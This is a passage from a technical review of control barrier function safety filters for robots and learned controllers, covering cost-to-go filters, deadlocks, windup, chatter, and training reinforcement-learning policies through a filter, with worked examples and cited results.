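$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}w(j)\,\big\|\pi_{\text{nom}}(x_j)-u_j\big\|_R^2 .$$

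Here $x_j$ and $u_j$ are the planned states and commands, $\pi_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal controller, $R$ is the matrix of weights, and $w(j)$ sets how much step $j$ counts. With $M=1$ this is the standard filter, and a larger $M$ makes it intervene earlier. The proof that the filter always finds another plan still holds, because it depends only on the constraints.

The sum includes the nominal controller's future commands, which a black box does not provide in advance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues obtain them by running the controller on a model of the machine in each cycle. On a small real drone, looking ten steps ahead reduced the average back-and-forth motion near the boundary from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. Others had penalised rapid changes in the applied command on a miniature race car, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reject this remedy for general use because it also smooths safe commands.

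Planning several steps ahead in every cycle takes time. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, move most of this work to the period before the machine starts. They define the *cost-to-go* $V^\star(x)$ as the smallest summed squared change with which any policy can keep to the barrier condition from state $x$ onwards. For the car and the network that always proposes zero acceleration, a similar function has a simple formula if the only requirement is to stay in the safe set:

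$$V=\frac{4v^3}{9d},$$

as long as the braking it calls for stays within 5 m/s². At 60 m and 20 m/s, $V$ is 59, the lowest total in the table of braking methods.

The cost-to-go reveals the hidden price of doing nothing. Add the present squared change to the rate at which $V$ rises, and the result for the car is

$$u^2+\dot V=\left(u+\frac{2v^2}{3d}\right)^2 .$$

This quantity is the *Bellman residual*, the extra cost of the present command compared with the best one. It is zero if the car brakes at $2v^2/(3d)$. If the car coasts at 60 m, the filter makes no change, but the smallest total the filter can still achieve rises by about 20 per second.

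For most machines nobody has such a formula, so Autenrieb and colleagues train a neural network $W_\theta$ to approximate $V^\star$. In each cycle their filter solves

$$\min_{u,\,\delta\ge0}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\delta^2$$

subject to two constraints. The command must satisfy the ordinary barrier condition, and it must satisfy

$$W_\theta(x_{k+1})-W_\theta(x_k)+\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2\ \le\ \eta+\delta .$$

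The left side is the residual for one time step, $\eta$ is a tolerance, $\delta$ is slack, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty on slack. If the ordinary filter's command has a small enough residual, the new filter applies the same command. Otherwise, it trades off a larger change now against the later benefit the network predicts.

Safety does not depend on the network's accuracy. The barrier condition has no slack, so every command the filter applies satisfies it. The learned constraint has unlimited slack, so the new filter has a solution whenever the ordinary one does. A badly trained network can cause unnecessary braking or swerving but not a collision. As with the ordinary filter, this guarantee assumes that the model is correct and that every safe state has an admissible command.

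The performance guarantee is weaker. If the learned constraint is added up over a run of $N$ steps, all values of $W_\theta$ cancel except the first and the last:

$$\text{summed change}\ \le\ W_\theta(x_0)-W_\theta(x_N)+N\eta+\sum_k\delta_k .$$

This bound holds even if $W_\theta$ is inaccurate, but nobody knows the total slack until the run ends. With a bad network, the total slack could be so large that the bound is useless. Autenrieb and colleagues state that the bound does not guarantee an improvement over the ordinary filter.

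### One hundred simulated flights

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor. They modelled it as a point with position and velocity, subject to air drag and controlled by a three-dimensional acceleration command. The nominal controller is a simple feedback law that steers the quadrotor towards a goal and does not account for the two large spherical obstacles near its path. Each run has 90 steps of 0.15 seconds.

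To generate training data for the network, an offline solver searched for the optimal safe path from many states, producing 7,619 examples from 800 starts. $\lambda$ and $\eta$ were set on 40 further starts, and the filter was then tested on 100 new ones. All the filters compared had to satisfy the same barrier conditions.

| Filter | Mean summed change | Mean time per step | Longest time per step |
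|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms | 7.0 ms |
| Filter based on task value | 188.8 | 0.50 ms | 10.8 ms |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.31 ms | 37.7 ms |
| Planner looking 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms | 81.3 ms |

The learned filter reduced the summed squared change by 49.5% compared with the ordinary filter, and its total was lower from each of the 100 starts. Two more networks, trained from different random initial weights, gave reductions of 50.6% and 49.2%. Every run with every filter was safe and reached the goal. Because the cost squares the changes, the root-mean-square change per step fell by less, from about 1.5 to 1.1 m/s².

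The planner did even better, with a mean cost 17% below the learned filter's. It took almost eight times as long per step, but even its slowest step fit within the 150 ms control cycle. The learned filter's speed would matter on a slower computer or in a faster loop.

The filter based on task value, by Milad Alipour Shahraki and Laurent Lessard, steers towards the command that would be best for the task if there were no constraints. It reduced the summed change by only 6%, but the comparison does not measure task performance, which the filter was designed to serve.

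One example shows how the learned filter reduces total cost. The quadrotor starts at rest, 14 m from its goal, with an obstacle ahead. The nominal command is admissible, so the ordinary filter leaves it unchanged and incurs no immediate cost. The learned filter changes the command by about 0.85 m/s², which adds an immediate cost of 0.72 but reduces the predicted future cost by 0.70. Over the whole run, the learned filter's cost is 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the ordinary filter and 74.4 for the best path the offline solver found. The quadrotor's closest distance to an obstacle is 22 cm with the learned filter and 6 cm with the ordinary one. The bound, computed after the flight, is 100.7, which is enough to prove the improvement for this start.

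The filter achieves this by changing a command that the barrier condition allows. It therefore no longer has pass-through, and an operator can't assume that safe commands will take effect unchanged.

The evidence also comes from a single simulated environment. The training, validation and test starts share the same two obstacles, goal and nominal controller, and the model is exact. With a moved obstacle or a new controller, $W_\theta$ would have been trained for a different problem and may need retraining. The method assumes that the nominal command depends only on the present state. A feedback law meets this condition, but a network with memory or a human pilot may respond differently in the same state.

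### What did the operator want?

A filter receives a command rather than the operator's purpose. In Krstic's description, the operator only sets targets, one designer writes the controller that pursues them, and another builds the filter. Only the filter's designer knows where the safety boundary lies, so the operator may unknowingly ask for something unsafe.

Staying close to the original command is reasonable if similar commands achieve its purpose about equally well. This is often true when a robot has to slow down a little, but it can fail when the choice is between two distinct manoeuvres. Suppose a driver accelerates hard to merge in front of a truck, and the filter rejects this as unsafe. The closest admissible command may be a weaker acceleration that leaves the car stuck beside the truck. Braking to merge behind the truck would be a larger change, but it would get the driver into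 the lane.

Even a filter that makes no change may not serve the operator. In one of Krstic's examples, the nominal controller drives the system away from the boundary so fast that, in theory, it gets infinitely far away in a finite time. The filter allows this because moving away from the boundary is safe, and Krstic replies that the user gets exactly what they asked for.

An early correction relies on a guess about what the controller will do next. For a network that never brakes, the filter with the smallest summed change starts to slow the car at 0.27 m/s² when the wall is a kilometre away. If the network would have braked in time, the summed change could have been zero. The filter keeps the car safe with any nominal controller, but it minimizes the summed change only if the controller behaves as predicted.

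The car example shows how confident a prediction must be to justify braking early. Suppose the car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the network will either start braking by itself at 50 m, hard enough to stop in time, or never brake. If the filter starts to slow the car at 60 m, the summed change is 59 if the network never brakes and about 10 if it does. If the filter instead waits until 50 m and steps in only if the network hasn't braked, the summed change is 71 if the network never brakes and zero if it does. Early braking gives the lower expected total if the network fails to brake in more than about 46% of such cases.

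The feedback law in the quadrotor test never reacts to the obstacles, so an early correction was bound to help. An F-16 pilot who dives towards the ground, however, usually intends to pull up and may have good reasons to fly low, so a large correction at the last moment serves the pilot better than a small early one.

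## What side effects do corrections have?

A correction changes the state in which the nominal controller makes its next decision. A controller that works well alone can therefore fail at its task once a filter is attached. The machine may stop permanently in front of an obstacle, drift away from its target or shake. The safety theorem guarantees only that the system stays out of the failure set, so it doesn't rule out any of these behaviors.

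### Stuck behind a pillar

Suppose a robot on a flat floor takes a velocity as its command. Its goal is behind a round pillar of radius 1.5 m, 3 m from the pillar's centre. The nominal controller steers straight at the goal, at a speed in m/s equal to the remaining distance in metres. The certificate $h$ is the distance to the pillar's surface.

If the robot starts exactly on the line through the goal and the pillar's centre, the barrier filter slows it down as it approaches. At the surface, 4.5 m from the goal, the nominal command is 4.5 m/s straight into the pillar. Let $n$ be the direction pointing away from the pillar. The filter removes the whole forbidden component, which here is the whole command:

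$$u=u_{\text{nom}}+4.5\,n=-4.5\,n+4.5\,n=0.$$

A correction can stop the robot and keep it stopped. Once the robot's state no longer changes, the controller repeats the same command and the filter repeats the same correction. This is called a *deadlock*, or in control theory an unwanted *equilibrium*.

Now suppose the robot touches the pillar a small distance $s$ to one side of the line. The controller pulls it back towards the line at speed $s$. But the surface is slightly tilted there, so part of the forward command pushes the robot outwards at a speed of $4.5\cdot s/1.5=3s$. Overall, the robot moves outwards at $2s$, and a deviation of 1 cm grows to 1 m in about 2.4 seconds. In practice, a little sensor noise would free this robot.

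A different controller can turn the same point into a trap. If the controller corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as forward ones, it pulls back at $6s$ against an outward push of $3s$, and the robot returns to the line. Any robot that touches the near side of the pillar less than 1.37 m from the line slides back to the deadlock. Without the pillar, this controller would reach the goal from anywhere. In general, the point is a trap if the ratio of sideways to forward correction exceeds the robot's distance from the goal divided by the pillar's radius. Wide pillars therefore trap robots more easily than narrow ones do, and a flat wall traps any robot that corrects sideways errors at all.

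The numbers come from Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*. Like the cruise control of Ames and colleagues, their controller is a single quadratic program with a hard barrier constraint and a soft task constraint. The soft constraint makes a *control Lyapunov function* $V$ decrease. $V$ is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and some command can always reduce it. The program can create unwanted equilibria on the boundary of the safe set and, for machines that move even under a zero command, inside it.

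For a robot whose command is its velocity, and for a convex $V$, a boundary equilibrium requires the gradients of $V$ and $h$ to be parallel, $\nabla V=c\,\nabla h$. The theorem states that it attracts nearby runs if

$$H_V-c\,H_h$$

is positive definite, where $H_V$ and $H_h$ are the matrices of second derivatives. The paper's own example doesn't quite meet this condition, because the difference is negative in the direction of the goal. But the proof uses only directions along the boundary, where the difference is $6-3=3$, so the equilibrium is stable as claimed.

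To fix this, Reis and colleagues let the program rotate $V$ as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the two gradients never line up. They prove that no boundary equilibria remain if $g$ has full rank, $h$ is convex and $V$ is not perfectly round. The last condition is needed because rotating a round function does not change it. Every run in their simulations reached the goal, although the theorem does not guarantee this. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible equilibria for a more general class of systems and proposes another modified program. Rotating $V$ means redesigning the controller, which is impossible if the controller is a black box.

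### Which deadlocks can the filter's designer remove?

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the ordinary barrier filter around a fixed controller that would reach its goal from every starting point without the filter. They prove that the filter creates unwanted equilibria only on the boundary of the safe set, at points where the correction exactly cancels the nominal motion. The location of these points doesn't depend on $\alpha$ or on which certificate the designers use for a given safe set, so tuning $\alpha$ can't free a robot stuck at one.

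Some equilibria are unavoidable. Robots that start far to the left of the pillar pass it on the left, and those far to the right pass it on the right. If the command varies continuously with the position, there must be a starting point in between from which the robot passes on neither side. Mestres and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate cases, the number of unwanted equilibria for a single bounded obstacle in the plane is odd, with one more unstable balance point than traps. The first pillar controller has one balance point, and the second has a trap with a balance point on either side.

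An unstable balance point is harmless in practice, so the aim is to avoid traps. Changing the controller doesn't always achieve this. Mestres and colleagues also describe an obstacle with a more complicated shape that creates a trap for every stabilising controller they consider.

Changing the filter's weights can help with traps and does not affect safety. If the filter gives sideways changes less than half the weight of forward changes for the second pillar controller, each correction includes a larger sideways push. This push exceeds the controller's pull towards the line, so the trap becomes a balance point. The right ratio depends on how strongly the controller pulls back, which the designers can estimate by watching its commands.

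A filter can also detect a deadlock, because it has access to both the proposed and the applied command. If the proposed command stays large for several seconds while the applied one is close to zero, the filter can add some motion along the boundary. This does not violate pass-through, since the proposed command was inadmissible. But it will not get the robot out of a dead end, which requires a planner that takes the goal into account. If the machine can safely stand still, a deadlock reduces only its performance.

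### From a stable loop to a runaway

A controller *stabilises* a target state if it brings the system back there from nearby states or, in the strongest sense, from every state. Near a target inside the safe set, the margin $h$ is positive and the nominal motion is slow, so the barrier filter leaves the commands unchanged and the controller still returns the system to the target. From further away, the filter can prevent that return.

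Suppose a vehicle on a straight track has position $p$ and speed $v$. The nominal controller sets the acceleration to $-p-2v$, which brings the vehicle to rest at $p=0$ from any start. A safety filter enforces an artificial rule, $v\ge p-1$, using the certificate $h=v-p+1$. At $p=2$ m and $v=2$ m/s, $h$ is 1 and the nominal acceleration is −6 m/s². With $\alpha=1$, the barrier condition requires at least +1 m/s², so the filter makes the vehicle speed up instead of braking. Three seconds later, the vehicle is 31 m from the target and moving away at about 30 m/s.

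The filter has enforced the rule perfectly, but beyond $p=1$ the rule requires the vehicle to move away from the target, so no safe controller could have brought it back. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer commands than state variables has a similar safe set, bounded by a single flat surface, for which any controller that keeps the system inside the set lets the state grow without limit in some runs.

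Whether this is dangerous depends on what the designers put in the failure set. If 30 m/s is too fast for the track, the failure set should have included that speed. Designers can prevent runaways without knowing the controller by also limiting position and speed, because a system that stays in a bounded safe set can't run away. If the safe set is unbounded but the obstacles are bounded, then for any given bounded region, a large enough $\alpha$ keeps runs that start there bounded.

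A system can stay within a bounded region and still never reach its target. In one three-dimensional example from the same paper, the system circles forever on the far side of a spherical obstacle for every choice of $\alpha$. In two dimensions, a large enough $\alpha$ prevents such cycles.

More exact results exist for linear machines with one flat safety boundary. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) describes the filtered system as switching between a nominal mode and a mode in which the filter acts. The second mode has its own rates of growth and decay, the *eigenvalues* of its matrix. If one of these is a positive real number, the state grows without limit in some runs. The vehicle on the track has such a rate, +1 per second. The paper also gives conditions under which every run reaches the target, and a method for designing a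 nominal controller that meets them.

*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) shows that for certain certificates, the rates in the filtered mode depend only on the barrier's tuning and not on the machine, the controller or the weights, which makes the result more useful for black boxes. With the high-order certificate for the car and the wall, for example, the car approaches the wall at the rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ while the constraint is active, whatever the network commands.

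But switching between two stable modes can produce an unstable system. Engineers can rule this out by finding a single *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that decreases in both modes. The paper gives an exact condition for a quadratic Lyapunov function to exist, but checking it requires the equations of the nominal controller.

Stability is guaranteed to survive if the safe set consists of all states in which a Lyapunov function of the unfiltered system is below some value. The nominal controller then keeps the system inside the set, so the filter never intervenes. For a network with no known Lyapunov function, designers can only run the filtered system from many starting states and look for failures.

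The filtered system may tolerate less disturbance than the nominal controller's designers intended, even if it still reaches its target. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) demonstrates this on a simple second-order aircraft model. It attributes the problem to safety constraints that ignore how the nominal controller and the machine behave together, and its alternative uses a model of both.

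### Chatter at the boundary

Suppose a robot must not cross a line on the floor, and its controller always commands 1 m/s towards it. The filter runs ten times a second and replaces inadmissible commands with a fallback that reverses at 1 m/s. When the robot is 5 cm from the line, the filter rejects the command and the robot backs away to 15 cm. There the command is admissible again, so the robot returns to 5 cm and the filter rejects the next command. This repeated switching is called chatter, and here it changes the velocity by 2 m/s in every control cycle. Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum behaves similarly under a switching filter that uses its fallback for a hundredth of a second at a time.

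A filter that applies the closest admissible command would let this robot roll up to the line and stop. Barrier filters can also oscillate if $\alpha$ is too large for the control cycle. With $\alpha=20$ and the robot 5 cm from the line, the continuous condition allows 1 m/s. At that speed, the robot is 5 cm past the line within a tenth of a second. The condition then requires it to reverse at 1 m/s, and the oscillation continues indefinitely.

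In that case, every second step violates the constraint. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that chatter can threaten safety as well as performance, even when the filter's calculations are correct for its model. Engineers usually measure a model's error during smoother motion, and rapid changes in the command may cause errors larger than the bound the filter relies on.

The multi-step predictive filter counts future changes as well as the present one. In its drone test, the target path reached 1.5 m to either side, but the filter kept the drone within 0.75 m. The table gives averages over five flights. The second column combines the command's rates of change over a whole flight, so a higher number means a jerkier command.

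| Filter | Rate of change of command (m/s) | Largest correction (m) | Steps changed, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| Counts one step | 30.3 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Counts one step, penalises rapid changes | 15.9 | 0.44 | 299 |
| Counts 2 steps | 23.2 | 0.45 | 81 |
| Counts 5 steps | 13.7 | 0.42 | 175 |
| Counts 10 steps | 6.2 | 0.30 | 194 |

Counting ten steps instead of one cut the rate of change by 80%, but the filter then changed the command more than twice as often. In simulation, it also took about 60% longer to solve each problem. The one-step filter chattered even in a simulation where the model was very accurate, so a better model alone does not stop the chattering.

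The multi-step filter suits a neural network but not a human pilot, because it has to query the controller in predicted states. Penalising rapid changes does not require these queries.

*Integral Control Barrier Functions for Dynamically Defined Control Laws* (2020) offers another way to smooth the command. The filter corrects the command's rate of change, and the machine receives the integral of the corrected rate. The command then varies smoothly even where the quadratic program's solution has a kink. Because the filter cannot change the command instantly, its certificate has to include the current command as well as the state.

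### States the network has never seen

Many robot controllers learn by imitating human demonstrations. If no demonstration included a filter, an override can put the robot in a position that the training data don't cover. The controller's next command may then be poor, which leads to another override and an even less familiar position.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested this on *diffusion policies*, networks that turn random noise into a short sequence of robot movements. They trained one network for each of three simulated manipulation tasks, using 200 human demonstrations per task, and added a ball that moved across the table. Without a filter, the robot had no protection against collisions but completed 91% of runs on average, versus 4% with a barrier filter.

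The paper's own filter never changes the robot's path. It computes a smooth trajectory through the network's planned movements and checks whether the robot could still stop safely along it, allowing for every motion the ball could make within its assumed speed limits. If the check fails, the robot brakes along the path it was already following. With this filter, the robot completed 69% of runs when it had to stop before any contact and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. The network receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so moving slowly does not produce unusual inputs.

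The comparison includes an unsafe variant labelled "off", which completed 70% and is apparently the same system with the safety check disabled. If it is, braking barely lowered the completion rate, and the drop from 91% came from the way the system turns the network's output into a trajectory. That step clearly affects completion, because a version that handled each movement separately completed only 41 to 44%.

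Römer and colleagues attribute the barrier filter's poor result to unfamiliar states. The success rates fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a barrier filter could also fail by keeping the arm away from an object it has to grasp. Römer and colleagues report a smaller advantage on real robots, where their filter beat reactive filters by 37%.

The safety guarantee holds for any command the network produces, so it still holds in unfamiliar states. But those states can lead to harm that the failure set doesn't include, such as dropping a glass. Designers can address this by retraining the network with its filter. If they don't have access to the network, they can choose corrections that resemble the demonstrations. Slowing down on the intended path is a good candidate if the network outputs a path and the machine can stop safely, which an aeroplane in flight cannot.

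### Controllers that remember their own commands

Many controllers have a memory, and an override can make it wrong. The classic example is an *integrator*, which adds up past errors so that the controller pushes harder the longer an error lasts. Suppose a robot's target is 1 m beyond the line it must not cross, and its controller commands

$$u=e+\int e\,dt,$$

where $e$ is the distance to the target. The filter holds the robot at the line for ten seconds, during which the integral grows to 10. The operator then moves the target to 1 m on the near side, so $e$ becomes −1. The controller should now reverse, but it commands $-1+10=9$ m/s towards the line. The integral falls by 1 each second, so the robot stays at the line for another nine seconds before it starts to back away. Engineers call this *windup*.

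A neural network with memory can make a similar mistake if it tracks the robot's position partly from its own commands. When the filter overrides a left turn, the network may continue as if the robot had turned. The safety theorem also covers the commands that follow, so the mismatch reduces performance but not safety. There appear to be few measurements of this effect under a safety filter, and its size for learned controllers is an open question.

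The standard fix for windup is to feed the command the machine actually received back to the controller. *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints* (2025) uses barrier functions to derive such a modification for controllers with integrators and tests it in simulation. The integral barrier method also avoids the mismatch when the controller accumulates changes, because the correction is added to the same running total. Both methods require access to the controller's equations.

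Designers can adjust a black-box controller only through its inputs and outputs. If the network outputs movements relative to the robot's position, the filter can add them to the measured position instead of the planned one. Römer and colleagues do this at the start of each new sequence. If the interface allows it, designers can also restart the controller after a long override. If the network takes its previous command as an input, they can supply the command that was actually applied. But a network trained without a filter has received only its own commands as that input, so the applied command may be unlike the inputs it was trained on.

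## Should the controller be trained with its filter?

Engineers can train a neural network first and attach the filter to the finished controller, or they can leave the filter on during training. A result in the review by Hsu and colleagues favours the second approach. It concerns a least-restrictive filter, which passes every command after which some policy could still keep the system safe. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward when the controller $\pi$ runs alone, and $J_\varphi(\pi)$ the total when it runs with the filter, both from a starting state in the safe set. Then

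$$\max_{\pi}J_\varphi(\pi)=\max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}J(\pi).$$

The best filtered controller performs as well as the best safe controller. It cannot perform better, because every filtered controller is safe, and it cannot perform worse, because the filter passes all of the best safe controller's commands unchanged. Developers can therefore leave safety to the filter and train the network on the task alone.

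The proof holds whatever the filter substitutes for a rejected command. Full braking and the closest admissible command allow the same best performance, because the filter never rejects the best controller's commands. The choice of substitute matters during training and for controllers that perform less well than the best one.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for reinforcement learning that holds for any algorithm used to optimise the task. The paper argues that, contrary to a common belief, enforcing safety need not limit performance. On simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, the filtered learners had no safety violations when the filter was valid, and performed at least as well as the baselines.

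The equation compares filtered controllers only with safe ones, and an unsafe controller may well score higher. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that shows this. A vehicle on a line must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. The best safe controller scored −219.4, while a controller that exceeded the limit in every run scored −187.5.

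The filter must also be least-restrictive, because training cannot recover performance that depends on commands the filter always blocks. In the same test, a network trained through an exact barrier filter reached −219.4 as well. A network trained through a cruder barrier, which ignored the limit on acceleration, reached only −241.4 with a cautious setting of $\alpha$. With a larger $\alpha$, the cruder barrier produced the controller that broke the rule in every run.

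### Filtering a finished controller

Adding a filter usually changes which controller is best. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by taking a shortcut through a doorway that is too narrow to be safe, or 8 points by going round. A network trained without a filter learns to take the shortcut. If engineers then add a filter, the robot stops at the doorway and earns nothing. A network trained with the filter learns to go round and earns 8 points, the most any safe controller can earn.

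*Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares training a network with and without its filter in simulated cruise control. The controlled car has a set speed of 30 m/s but must follow a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the cost penalises both strong acceleration and deviation from the set speed. A network with a barrier filter added after training had an average cost of 818 over five starts, compared with 258 for a network trained through the filter.

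This comparison overstates the harm done by the late filter. The first network already had a cost of 640 without a filter, so the filter accounts for only 178 of the 560 points between the two results. Still, a simple rule that always picks a command well inside the admissible set had a cost of 735, which was lower than the filtered network's.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the question in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 m field. In the first version, each robot races to the other's end of the field. In the second, one robot attacks a target line and its opponent defends it until time runs out. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

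Wu and colleagues first extend the separation result to games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Wu and colleagues prove that with least-restrictive filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game in which both players must choose safe strategies. The argument is the same as before. If a player had a better safe strategy, the filter would pass it unchanged, so it would also be better in the filtered game. The theorem does not cover opponents that use unsafe strategies.

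The researchers first trained a filter, then trained the players with it switched on. For comparison, they trained other players with four standard methods that discourage violations, and tested those players with and without the same filter. The table shows the results for the attack-and-defence game, in percent.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added later | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later |
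|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| Limit on violations in each update | 22.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| Limit with an adjustable penalty | 63.0 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |

The players trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games and stayed safe in 87.9%. Adding the filter later made three of the four other groups safer, but three of the four won less often. In the symmetric game, adding the filter later made all four groups safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The best of these groups won 53.5% of its games with the filter, while the players trained with it won 76.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that the other players kept proposing unsafe commands, so the filter kept interrupting them.

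They also had a real robot play against a person, ten times in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored seven times as attacker and defended successfully seven times. The next best method succeeded five times as attacker and six as defender, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hardware trials did not include the players that received the filter only after training.

Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result when they removed training through the filter from their method. In a simulated task where a car drives in circles within boundaries, this lowered the controller's average score from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%.

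However, a filter added after training sometimes works almost as well. Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot with 29 driven joints that had to walk at a requested speed without entering areas marked as occupied by people. An ordinary walking controller entered such an area in about 800 of 4,096 walks. Their controller, trained through its filter, did so in 2 and kept 97% of the ordinary controller's reward. With a simple barrier filter attached, the ordinary controller did so in 12 and earned almost exactly the same reward. This filter changed the requested walking speed instead of the joint commands, so the network probably received requests much like those in its training.

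In a harder version, the robot gets pushed at the start. Only entering a protected area counts as a failure, so falling is allowed. The robot trained through the filter learned to fall away from the person when it could not keep its balance. It stayed out of the protected areas in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the most cautious barrier filter, but its task reward was about 30% lower.

### Which command gets the credit?

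A reinforcement learning algorithm tries commands, estimates how much reward follows each one, and adjusts the network to issue the better ones more often. With a filter, each step has a proposed command and an applied command, and the algorithm's designers must decide which one to credit with the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes the options in its subtitle as safeguarding the environment or the policy.

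The first option is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The algorithm records the proposed command and attributes whatever happens next to that command. This is easy to set up because the algorithm needs no information about the filter. But different proposed commands can have identical results, a problem called *action aliasing*.

When the car is 50 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, a barrier filter with $\alpha=1$ allows an acceleration of at most −2.5 m/s². Whether the network proposes 0, +1 or +3 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² and earns the same reward, so the training algorithm cannot use the reward to improve these proposals. If the passengers would prefer braking at 4 m/s² now to braking harder later, the algorithm can discover this only if it happens to try a command below −2.5 m/s². If the network proposes +1 m/s² and the algorithm explores by adding random noise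 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², such a command is seven standard deviations away and occurs about once in a trillion attempts.

In the second option, the filter counts as the last layer of the network. The algorithm gives the credit to the applied command and uses the chain rule to work out how a change in the proposal would affect it. For a barrier filter with one active constraint and equal weights, the derivative of the applied command with respect to the proposed one is

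$$I-\frac{b^\top b}{\|b\|^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is the effect of the command on the rate of change of $h$. This matrix deletes the part of the learning signal that points in the direction of $b$. For the robot that moves towards a wall and along it at the same time, the algorithm still learns whether moving faster along the wall would help, but nothing about the speed towards the wall. The car's command has only one component, so the whole signal disappears.

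Mixing the two options creates another problem. Suppose the algorithm estimates rewards for applied commands but updates the network as if its own command had been applied. At −2.5 m/s², the estimated reward may increase with less braking, because the car would reach its destination sooner. The algorithm therefore raises the proposal from +1 to +2 and then to +3, which has no effect on the car. Because changing a network's output in one state also affects its output in others, the network may start proposing higher commands in states where the filter does pass them.

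Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, note that a controller learned without regard to the projection is generally not optimal once its commands are projected. They analyse how to restore optimality for two families of algorithms. The first is *Q-learning*, which estimates the action-value function $Q$ and then picks the command with the highest value. To restore optimality, the controller searches for the best command among the admissible ones instead of projecting the best command overall. For the driver merging near a truck, this search finds the option of braking and merging behind.

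The second family, *policy gradient* methods, adjusts the network directly. Gros and colleagues derive corrections that remove the distortion, so the estimated gradient is right on average. But where the reward is flat, the correct gradient is zero and still gives no direction for adjusting the network.

Training with a filter is hardest when the filter switches to a fallback policy, because the applied command then doesn't depend on the network at all. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* demonstrates this with a cart that balances a pole. The task is to hold the cart at the centre, or 10 cm or 20 cm away from it, but the fallback policy returns it to the centre. For the two off-centre targets, the filter intervened less and less often for about 20,000 steps, but the interventions then stopped becoming rarer. At the same time, the errors in the estimated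 rewards grew sharply.

### Restoring the learning signal

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command, for example $c\,\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$, where $u$ is the applied command, $u_{\text{nom}}$ the proposed one and $c$ a positive constant. If the car's network proposes +1 m/s² and the filter applies −2.5, the penalty is $12.25c$. The penalty shrinks as the proposal approaches −2.5, so the training algorithm can again determine which way to adjust the proposal.

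In principle, this penalty need not reduce performance. Any filtered controller could instead propose the commands that the filter applies, and the machine would move the same way without penalty. In practice, the algorithm explores by adding noise. Near the boundary, some of the noisy commands are inadmissible and incur the penalty, so the controller learns to stay farther from the boundary than necessary. A small network may also be unable to reproduce the filter's corrections.

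Designers can also set a budget for corrections instead of a fixed penalty. In *Who Earns the Safety?*, Yifan Wang (2026) adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it while the average correction exceeds the budget and lowering it when the average is below the budget.

Another remedy is to build the filter into the network in a way that avoids aliasing. Yang and colleagues compare two designs. The first ends in a differentiable quadratic program, which is the ordinary barrier filter in a form the algorithm can differentiate. This design produced the cost of 258 in the cruise control test.

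The second design uses a *gauge map*, which stretches the range of the network's outputs to fit the admissible set. For the car at 50 m, the admissible commands run from −5 to −2.5 m/s². The network outputs a number between −1 and 1, and the map turns −1 into −5, 0 into −3.75 and 1 into −2.5. Different outputs always give different commands, so there is no flat region. In the cruise control test, this design had a cost of 271, slightly higher than the first design's, but it needed less computation.

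Both designs take much longer to train than an ordinary network. One pass through the training data took 0.03 seconds without a filter, 8.3 seconds with the gauge map and 11 seconds with the quadratic program. A network trained with the gauge map also cannot be run without it or given a different kind of filter later, because an output such as 0.6 is not a command until the map converts it into one.

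The method in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, called AutoSafe, replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. It applies

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{nom}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{fb}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1},$$

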